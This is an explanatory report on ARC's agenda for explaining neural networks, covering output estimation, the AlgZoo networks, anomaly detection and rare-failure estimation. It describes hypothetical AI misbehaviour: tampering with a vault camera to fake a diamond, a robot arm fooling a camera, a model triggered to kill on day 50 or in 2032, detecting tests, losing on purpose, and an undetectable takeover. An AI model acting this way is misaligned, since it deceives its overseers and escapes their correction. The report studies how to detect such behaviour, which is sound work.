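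A small error in the estimated average output does not rule out structure in the network. A network trained to answer +1 or −1 to a balanced set of questions has an average output near 0 whether it answers them well or badly, so the default guess of 0 has a small error in either case. The results on random networks do not explain anything that a network has learned.

ARC also tried using its estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of the difference between their outputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on sampled inputs. ARC suggests that the estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network learned, since they have good guarantees only for random weights.

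## Building the explanation while the network is trained

Every network has random weights before training, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a method for updating an explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC could then begin with an empty explanation and end with one that accounts for everything the network has learned. Nobody has found such a method, and ARC expects finding one to be much harder than the base case.

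### Searching for both at once

In a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano argued that finding an explanation might take no more computation than finding the network. Suppose someone finds a network by trying every possible setting of its weights. If the weights take up n bits, there are 2ⁿ settings. If a good explanation also fits into n bits, and a program can score explanations, then trying every explanation takes about as many attempts.

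Local search is a closer model of real training than trying every possibility. It makes small random changes to the weights and keeps those that improve the network. For the argument to work here, a good explanation of the current network must be updatable after each step with an edit no larger than the change to the weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which way to change the weights instead of trying random changes. Christiano found it harder to analyze but thought that an argument covering local search would very plausibly extend to it.

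The claim about length is false as stated. The Game of Life has simple rules for turning the cells of a grid on and off, which take about 200 bits to state. But some regularities in the cells' behavior arise from particular patterns, such as gliders, which travel across the grid. A regularity might depend on a pattern of 250 cells, so its explanation can be longer than the rules.

Christiano answered that gliders matter only if they often emerge from random starting positions, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find one. The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the network and running it. Christiano had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample.

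### Why a finished network may be too late

In the personal account that the Alignment Research Center published in June 2026, Mike Winer warns that trying to explain a network only after training it would be hopeless if the weights hid the network's workings as well as the best cryptographic scrambling hides a program's.

But the structure must have entered the weights at some point during training. ARC wants to record it as it appears. Whenever the network learns a new rule of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of Go position, the same rule should be added to the explanation. Winer thinks this is likely to be possible even when the rules can't be extracted from the finished weights.

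David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, pointed out that a company might stop training models from scratch and only adjust one it had built years earlier. ARC would then have missed the part of training it most needed to see. He understood ARC to believe that this could make the plan fail unless the company agreed to start training again from scratch.

A language model also spends most of its training predicting the next word, before anyone asks it to do a particular job. The explanation would have to account for that general ability first and then adapt to specific behavior as quickly as the model does. Matolcsi accepted that this was possible in theory but found it very daunting.

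### Advice that cannot just contain the answer

In the matching sampling principle for random networks, the estimator receives only the weights. The Alignment Research Center has a second version for networks with structure, in which the estimator also receives an explanation π, or "advice". For every setting of the weights θ, some explanation at most a constant factor longer than θ should make the estimator at least as accurate as sampling in the same time.

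The principle as stated has a loophole. If the task is to estimate a network's average output, π can be that number. π is then short, and the estimator is fast and perfectly accurate because it only has to copy π, but π explains nothing.

ARC closes the loophole by asking many questions about the same network. The network now takes two inputs, a question c and a random input x, and π has to be fixed before anyone draws c. For a network that plays chess, c could be a position and x the random choices made during the rest of the game. The estimator then has to say how often the network wins from that position. It must satisfy

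$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

A list of all the answers would now be too long. If each question takes 50 bits to state, there are about 10¹⁵ possible questions. A list with as many entries as a billion-parameter network has weights would cover only one in a million of them.

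The questions have to be random because nobody could guarantee good answers to every question. A question might encode a complicated computer program, and advice written before anyone chose the program could not describe it.

So far the principle promises only that a suitable explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds a way to find it. Let T be the training program, which turns a string of random bits s into weights, and let E be an explaining program that sees the same bits:

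$$\theta = T(s), \qquad \pi = E(s), \qquad \mathrm{Time}(E) \le O(\mathrm{Time}(T))$$

The bits determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so E can follow every step. The accuracy requirement is the same as before, except that it now averages over s as well as c. The conjecture is useful because it limits E's running time. If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

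ARC does not require the estimator to check that π is true, because some facts about a network have no short justification. Suppose T draws a million random sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. That output will typically be almost five standard deviations above the usual value, and nothing in the weights explains why. E can describe how T selected the weights but can't give a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the description unchecked. Requiring a check would mean multiplying the estimator's allowed running time by the length of θ, which ARC does not expect to be practical.

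The developers have reason to trust π because they run E themselves and the conjecture requires E's advice to give accurate estimates on average. Trusting π would be unsafe if an opponent had written it, since well-chosen arguments can move an estimate to almost any value.

### A network with one trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network used a very simple one, with a single, very wide hidden layer. The weights leading into that layer stay random, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden units into a number f(x). A final activation function, such as ReLU, turns f(x) into the output.

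Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the higher cumulants are small, but training can make them large. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and training makes f(x) equal to x₁x₂. This output also has mean 0 and variance 1. If it were normally distributed too, its average after a ReLU would be 0.40, but the true average is 1/π, or about 0.32. Widening the hidden layer does not reduce this error, because f is still the same function.

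ARC's alternative is to write f as a polynomial and record the coefficients. For x₁x₂ they fit into a 2 × 2 table A, with 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two places. One can then calculate the cumulants of f by linking copies of the table. Two copies give the variance, which is 1. Four copies linked in a ring give the fourth cumulant:

$$48\sum_{i,j,k,l} A_{ij}A_{jk}A_{kl}A_{li} = 48 \times \frac18 = 6$$

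The 48 is the number of ways to make the ring. Including this cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.40 to 0.30, which is much closer to 0.32.

In general f needs a table for each degree, and with n₀ inputs the table for degree d has n₀ᵈ entries. These tables, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) named after the Hebrew letter shin, are the advice. ARC found that π has room for all the necessary tables if the hidden layer has more units than the number of runs that sampling would use. It also believes that E can learn them alongside gradient descent.

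Adding up the links remained unsolved. Tables of degree three and higher can be linked in a vast number of ways, and the full sum is infinite. If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise it has to identify the negligible combinations without computing each one. ARC reported substantial partial progress on this problem in November 2025. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* still listed learned networks as a key open challenge.

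### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC has also worked from the other direction, by taking small networks that are already trained and trying to explain them by hand. The best-studied ones in its AlgZoo collection read a list of numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second largest. Hilton describes three of them:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Explanation |
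|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete, and about as cheap as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no good estimate of the accuracy |

The smallest network has two hidden units. ARC built an ideal version by hand in which, after reading x₀ and x₁, the units hold

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$$

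Only one of these is positive, and it shows which number is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same. For some inputs, it multiplies the two numbers by slightly different factors before comparing them. The factors agree to within about one part in 2,000, so the network goes wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. From this, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have required tens of thousands of runs.

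By ARC's surprise accounting, the explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise, more than half of it from how closely the multiples match. Making them match plausibly took about that much optimization during training, so ARC considers the network fully understood. However, the analysis essentially checks every case, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

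That approach fails for the network with 432 parameters. Researchers instead looked for units with a recognizable role and found five among the sixteen. One roughly holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Others help to track the largest number when one position is left out. This is useful because the second largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. Using the same idea, ARC built a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it needs 22 hidden units. Most of the other eleven units in the trained network have dense connections that nobody has matched to the handmade design. ARC also has not calculated how much its approximations matter, so it cannot use what it knows to estimate the trained network's accuracy.

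Hilton made this a public challenge and said that matching sampling would be a major research breakthrough. An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so a method has to work on average when noise is added to the weights. Several readers described more of the circuit, partly by fitting formulas to the activity they observed, but to meet the challenge they would have to deduce those formulas from the weights.

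A reader commenting on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's 2026 post explaining the decision to rejoin the center, reported a complete account of the 432-parameter network. It gives an accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure. Such close agreement is a reason for doubt, because sampling would need tens of billions of runs to be that precise. The reader may have sorted the errors in a sample into types instead of deducing how common they are, and the code is private. Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone for ARC.

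### What the advice should look like

The hand analyses are preparation for the Alignment Research Center's ultimate goal, an algorithm that writes the explanation. The center therefore has to decide what the algorithm should write, and it suspects that the explanation should identify which higher cumulants to track. In the earlier example of a hundred identical pairs of units, an estimator given the information that the pairs are copies would keep the fourth cumulant, and its error would fall from 27% to 16%.

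A more general idea is compression. The advice would describe a distribution of weights from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The estimator could then treat the network as random again, but drawn from this new distribution. For the hundred pairs, sampling from the distribution would mean drawing one pair and copying it 99 times.

The chess and Go program AlphaZero shows why short descriptions are not enough. It learned by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules, the learning method and a random seed would reproduce its weights exactly. But running that program would repeat all of the training. Winer suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

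Compressing the weights can also miss the relevant structure. A network might begin by running its own weights through a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The weights could then look random even though the function's output contains the relevant structure.

Winer says many of these ideas are half-baked because ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand." Winer thinks good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be a huge red flag. Lacking such examples is a more basic problem than lacking an explanation for any one network, because a search for explanations can't begin until someone has decided what form they take.

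### Facts that have to come from the data

Matolcsi's main objection was about a different gap. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended Matolcsi's three posts to anyone wanting to understand the case against ARC's plan. Christiano answered the first post at length in 2026.

ARC calls the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" an empirical regularity, a fact about the data that someone has to observe. Matolcsi worried that ARC had no rule against accepting a model's good behavior as an empirical regularity too. Christiano conceded that this was a serious problem in 2025. At the time, ARC expected to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns. That value follows from the rules of chess, so someone who accepts it without explanation has no principled reason to refuse to accept "the model tells the truth" the same way.

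ARC's 2026 rule allows only facts about outside data to go unexplained, so the queen's value also needs an explanation. For example, it should be possible to deduce how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's win rate against a given opponent, and the deduction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing out games.

ARC now wants the simplest collection of facts about the data from which the network's performance follows, rather than a dividing line between facts. Recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters. The claim "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because specifying which inputs the claim covers requires the whole model. Someone could invent a source of data that discards every input on which the model misbehaves, but no sensible learning method would settle on that hypothesis.

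The reply is an improvement because it gives a reason for treating the two facts differently. But it assumes that dangerous behavior always involves complex internal mechanisms, and it relies on a measure of simplicity that ARC has not worked out. Christiano expects to be able to test the approach quickly, but only after ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

Matolcsi was willing to see ARC practice on such settings first but feared that doing so would leave the hardest questions unaddressed. A colleague still at ARC initially hoped to get far without settling the question of real data, but agreed after further discussion that any realistic use would have to address it, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

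### Spending effort on the right facts

Even when facts do have explanations, a search can pursue the wrong ones. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that derives the two facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. A search that rewards better explanations could therefore spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. Matolcsi pointed out that there is no limit to how long such work could take, and the search might run out of time before it reached anything relevant to safety.

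One defender of the plan replied that training already solves this problem. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorize and which to derive from a general rule. Gradient descent determines this by reducing the error, and a good way of scoring explanations might do the same for them. Matolcsi was not convinced, because an explanation must also account for any hidden scheming, even scheming that doesn't affect performance, while ignoring countless other things that don't affect it either.

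Christiano's 2026 answer changes the estimator. The original one, G(Y | π), had to produce its best guess for Y from the explanation alone. ARC now imagines a family of estimators,

$$G_m(Y \mid \pi)$$

where m is the amount of computation allowed. If Y is a random quantity, π can be empty and the estimate improves as m grows, as it does for random networks. If Y depends on a structured network, π describes the structure, and further computation fills in the details. For the circuit with 100 inputs of which only ten matter, π would state which ten, and the estimator would use its budget to check their 1,024 combinations.

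A single explanation now has to cover all typical questions about a network, so nobody has to decide in advance which behavior deserves the most effort. ARC still hopes to keep that explanation about as long as the network. A very specific question may need extra information, but at most about as much as the question itself contains. On this view, an explanation that describes falling apples and the Moon's orbit separately is good enough if the model never connected them.

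If ARC builds the explanation during training, it does not have to choose which parts of the network to explain, but it must explain all of the network's learned structure. It still has to choose which facts about the data to record. Christiano would record whatever is needed to predict how well the model performs, on the grounds that training would not have led the model to learn anything else.

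### Tools, people and goals

A model that runs code or searches the web depends on things outside its weights. ARC's answer in 2025 was that an explanation should contain as much information about the outside world as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's insistence on explaining what really happens. If the explanation contains only the model's representation of its calculator, it seems to explain the model's confidence in its answers but not why they are right.

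Christiano replied that the aim is to explain the model's actual accuracy, so the explanation may include facts about the environment, for example that the calculator returns correct answers. ARC would learn these facts from data, much as a model does, and take them as given when analyzing the model.

This requires learning from examples, which ARC otherwise forbids. Winer justifies the exception by noting that gradient descent has optimized the model's parameters to look good, possibly even to fool us, while nothing has optimized the world in this way. Learning about the data first can also make better use of each example. Suppose we have 1,000 values from a bell curve and want to know how often a value exceeds 2. We know the variance is 1, but we don't know that the mean is 0. The correct answer is 2.3%. Counting the values above 2 gives a typical error of 0.47 percentage points. Estimating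 the mean and calculating the answer from it reduces the error to 0.17 points. The gain disappears if the data do not follow the assumed curve, and nobody knows the right curve for the messages people send to a chatbot.

Some good explanations refer to goals. We expect food on a store's shelves because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, even if we know nothing about the deliveries. Matolcsi saw no way to explain a world full of people and AI systems concisely without referring to goals. But if a model hands its task to another AI, "the other AI is competent and wants to succeed" is equally true whether that AI succeeds honestly or by cheating.

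Christiano agreed and said that ARC's methods are only meant to align the systems that people train now. If a model builds another AI, the model will itself be unsure whether the new system is safe, and ARC's methods do not guarantee that it will find out.

The explanations would not describe the model's own goals either. If a chess program sometimes lost on purpose, the estimator would give a lower chance of winning in those games, because whatever makes the program hold back also makes it lose. It would never output that the program was losing on purpose.

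### The odds

Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about 0%, and recalled that people at ARC usually said 10–20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides the plan into two bets. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but "less than 50-50" that finding the explanations of neural networks is tractable.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To reach them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, extend the methods to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that can't be answered by sampling but should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

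Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a similar long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, but now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey mainly cites urgent needs, such as investigating misbehavior by current models, so the change is only weak evidence that full understanding is unachievable.

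The AlgZoo networks use no outside data, so they are a direct test of ARC's plan. Matolcsi had written that he would be extremely surprised if a single method could explain several small networks on different tasks, and that such a method would give him hope for the larger plan. Christiano thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

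## Checking why a camera shows a diamond, and estimating rare failures

If ARC learns to explain trained networks, it mainly wants to use the explanations to check whether a good result came about in the usual way, and to estimate how often a network fails when the failures are too rare to appear in tests.

### The vault

ARC's first technical report describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Robbers try to steal the diamond, and people judge the AI by whether a camera still shows it. The AI might learn to keep the robbers out, or it might find it easier to tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond after the real one is gone. Training based on the camera picture would reward both behaviors, because the picture is the same either way.

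An AI that plans the tampering presumably has some internal record that the diamond will be gone. ARC uses "eliciting latent knowledge" to refer to the problem of training an AI to report what it believes, rather than what a person watching the camera would believe. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, a co-author of the 2022 paper, said that the diamond stands for people who are alive and well. The camera stands for all the instruments that could show whether they are.

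In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) describes how OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would have exposed this. However, Neyman thinks better oversight may not be enough, because a sufficiently advanced AI could deliberately exploit gaps in it.

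One could record a network's internal values on trusted inputs and flag any new input that produces unusual ones. Neyman objects that this gives equal weight to values that hardly affect the network's behavior, and that it can miss patterns that only show up in combinations, such as the product of three values. ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks only at the features that explain why the network does well.

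### A circuit that outputs 1 for two reasons

The proposal needs a set of trusted inputs on which the network M behaves as intended, and a program R that scores its behavior, for example by looking for a diamond in the picture. ARC would first find an explanation π of the high average score on the trusted inputs. When a new input x\* also gets a high score, the estimator computes

$$G\big(R(x^*, M(x^*)) \mid \pi\big)$$

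We already know the score from running the network. The estimate is useful because it relies only on the contents of π. A high estimate means that the reasons that applied to the trusted inputs also account for the new score. If the estimate is low, the score has some other cause, and the detector raises an alarm.

Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates this with a small circuit. It takes three positive whole numbers a, b and c, and outputs 1 if max(a, b) = max(b, c). This usually happens because b is the largest, so that both sides equal b. The only other way is for a and c to be equal and larger than b. Let π be a proof that the circuit outputs 1 whenever neither a nor c exceeds b. A good estimator should then behave like this:

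| Input (a, b, c) | Output | Estimate given π | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 8, 5) | 1 | 1 | Normal |
| (7, 2, 7) | 1 | Near 0 | Anomaly |
| (7, 2, 4) | 0 | Near 0 | Nothing to explain |

Since π doesn't mention the case a = c, it gives the estimator no basis for predicting a 1 on (7, 2, 7). In the vault example, the case where b is largest corresponds to a real diamond, and a = c corresponds to a tampered camera. The thesis also describes a hypothetical financial assistant that gets a high score for making a profit without any visible illegality. It could earn that score by trading well, or by laundering money and hiding the evidence.

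Whether the detector flags (7, 2, 7) depends on how much π has to explain. If the numbers run from 1 to 100, the proof about b covers 98.6% of the inputs that give 1, and the case a = c makes up the other 1.4%. If π has to cover 98% of these inputs, it can leave out a = c, and the detector will flag (7, 2, 7). If π has to cover 99%, it must include a = c, and (7, 2, 7) will pass as normal. This question does not come up in the thesis because Neyman chose π by hand.

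### False alarms

Suppose an AI checks every day whether it is day 50, when it plans to start killing people, but its training covers only the first 40 days. Xu argues that any explanation of its good behavior in training must include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the detector raises an alarm even if nobody knows what the AI is about to do. But a harmless AI that had never seen a date after 2023 could set off the same alarm on January 1, 2024.

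Xu expects few false alarms if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. After a million trusted inputs, any harmless event much more common than one in a million has probably already occurred. Filan objected that new things keep happening, such as an attempted coup in Russia, and that an AI journalist would have to respond to them. Such events could be common as a group even though each one may be rare.

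The AI might also have to do something new to protect the diamond. In Filan's example, the devil appears and the AI can save the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu answers that the diamond may be in the vault for any reason, including a chess victory, but it should appear on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is in the vault.

Xu makes this more precise by adding a scale to the vault. During training, a diamond is present half the time, and the camera and the scale each detect a diamond half the time. Both detect one together half the time, rather than the quarter of the time expected if they were independent, because the same diamond sets off both. A good explanation of the training data must include this common cause. Each instrument also malfunctions occasionally, but they malfunction together so rarely that the explanation can assume they never do.

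Now a robber arrives, and the AI can pull any of five levers at a cost of $1 each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale register one. Tampering costs $2 and the wall costs $3, so a search for the cheapest plan will choose tampering. Xu tests whether an explanation of why each instrument detects a diamond also implies that both do. The wall passes because one real diamond sets off both instruments. Tampering relies on two separate faults, and the explanation may still include the assumption that faults never coincide, so tampering fails the test.

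Filan pointed out that the AI's wish to fool both instruments is a common cause too. Xu replied that the wish doesn't guarantee the plan will work, so the explanation has to describe what the plan does to each instrument. Xu admitted to being somewhat confused on this point. The test might also flag an AI that improves the cameras. Xu suggested that people could make such changes gradually, using the old cameras to collect new trusted data. Xu said the approach as a whole would most likely yield nothing.

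Anomaly detection has yielded little so far. In the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 account, Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for one. Some of Winer's colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on why models perform well. Without a conjecture to prove or refute, examples like the levers only show what a solution should do.

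### Failures too rare to sample

Low probability estimation means estimating a network's chance of failure when failures are too rare to measure by sampling. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) explains that these small chances matter because they can grow enormously when the inputs change. Suppose a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers can show it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model may detect inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested. Someone who could read the network's internal structure might find the branch that depends on the date without needing a convincing fake article.

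Knowing the structure can also reduce the computation needed. In the earlier example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, about three million runs are enough instead of 10¹⁸. In Hilton's version, the conditions are three neurons that each check a different detail, such as the president's name. The estimator can account for the danger of all three firing together even if nobody can write an input that makes this happen.

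The calculation can be badly wrong if the properties are not independent. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property occurs in two of 10,000 prompts, independence gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹². But if one in ten of the unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the true probability would be 1 in 50,000, or 2.5 million times higher. A sample of 10,000 prompts would probably still contain no failure. The correlation depends on what people write, so it may not be possible to find it from the network's weights.

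According to Matolcsi, ARC's position is that the estimator only has to account for such relations if the model knows about them. He finds this reasonable, but thinks it rules out useful predictions of ordinary misbehavior, because a model usually doesn't know how often something will trigger it. He also spent a year at ARC without understanding exactly what the phrase "what the model knows" meant.

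### Experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random text in eight ways, for example from English words, Spanish words or hexadecimal characters, and drew each token (a word or part of a word) independently. Instead of a real failure, they used a harmless event, which occurred when the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular target. They measured the targets' probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs and chose targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities.

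Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution q, which makes the target more likely than the original distribution p does, and then corrects for the change:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

If q makes an input 1,000 times as likely as before, each success with that input counts as 1/1,000. One version favored individual tokens that raised the target's score. Another moved between possible inputs by replacing one token at a time, which let it find useful combinations of tokens.

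The methods based on internal activations did not need to find an input that produced the target. The simplest assumed that the gap between the target's score and the highest score followed a bell curve. A better one split the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, assumed they were independent, and paired every example of one part with every example of the other. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Sorting the examples let the method count the pairs that produced the target without checking each one.

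Importance sampling did best, followed by the methods based on activations, and both beat plain sampling. Matolcsi rightly calls this a negative result for ARC's approach, but the test was limited because the activation methods used only the end of the network. Unlike a heuristic estimate, importance sampling also needs a triggering input, so it fails when no one can find one, as with the network that raises an alarm only if SHA-256 outputs all zeros.

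The ranking depends partly on how one scores the errors. Wu and Hilton used the penalty r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose a penalty that stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate.

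Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while the method that presumes independence tended to give estimates that were too high. Uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, which matters most for extreme values. The new method approaches the target in stages. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the target, generates new states near them, and repeats. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the states would reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method that presumes independence could do better because it tended to overestimate.

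Other researchers have extended sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adjusts the model's activations, instead of the input, so that harmful answers become more common. It then samples from the altered model and corrects for the change. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe responses in ten models with public weights and in proprietary models that outsiders can only query. It claims accuracy only for probabilities that direct sampling could also check. Developers can use such methods now, but the estimates do not explain why a model fails.

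### Training against the estimate

ARC eventually wants to train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. Testers would only have to guess a distribution of inputs that sometimes includes a trigger, not the exact trigger. For the model triggered by evidence that the year is 2032, they could randomize the president's name and other details in the articles and hope that some versions are convincing.

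Matolcsi doubts that people can describe realistic distributions of this kind, and worries that a model trained against an imperfect estimate will learn to exploit its errors. Some triggers are also too improbable for the method to detect. For example, a model might behave well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The chance that a randomly chosen prime of the right length is one of them is about 10⁻³⁰⁵. Even a tiny error elsewhere in the estimate would be far larger than this trigger's contribution, so training would not remove the bad behavior. Hilton suggests that testers might define a distribution indirectly, for example as all inputs that a cryptographic function turns into a long string of zeros. This would make a trigger based on that function common in the distribution, but only if someone thought of the trigger first.

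Matolcsi's main doubt is whether good estimates are possible. He asks how likely it is that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, would write at least 100 words and end with a particular death threat. A response could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he sees no hope of adding up their probabilities. He has more hope that anomaly detection will produce some useful techniques, even though ARC has set it aside.

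### Deciding what counts as failure

Both plans need a program that scores behavior. Hilton says that defining a catastrophe would remain a problem even if ARC could estimate the probability of any well-defined event. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's plan is what to align a model to. Part of the difficulty is distinguishing behavior that makes the world better from behavior that makes the user think it is better.

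In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests using the estimator to predict how likely an incident is to look horribly wrong if someone investigated it. The probability should rise sharply when a model begins to take over. But this fails if the model can take over in a way that no investigation would reveal, as with the tampered camera. Low probability estimation therefore does not remove the need for something like anomaly detection.

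A commenter in the same discussion doubts that any analysis of a network could settle whether it is aligned, because the commenter sees alignment as a relation between a system, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances. The commenter argues that following an instruction literally can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, and that nothing in the weights determines which differences matter. The commenter accepts that explanations could provide strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without confirmation. Even if ARC could accurately estimate how often a checker will report a failure, people would still have to decide what the checker should look for.

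Hilton thinks a working formal framework would be useful beyond these two plans. It would give interpretability researchers an exact definition of an explanation, and they could compare explanations by the accuracy of the estimates each one makes possible.
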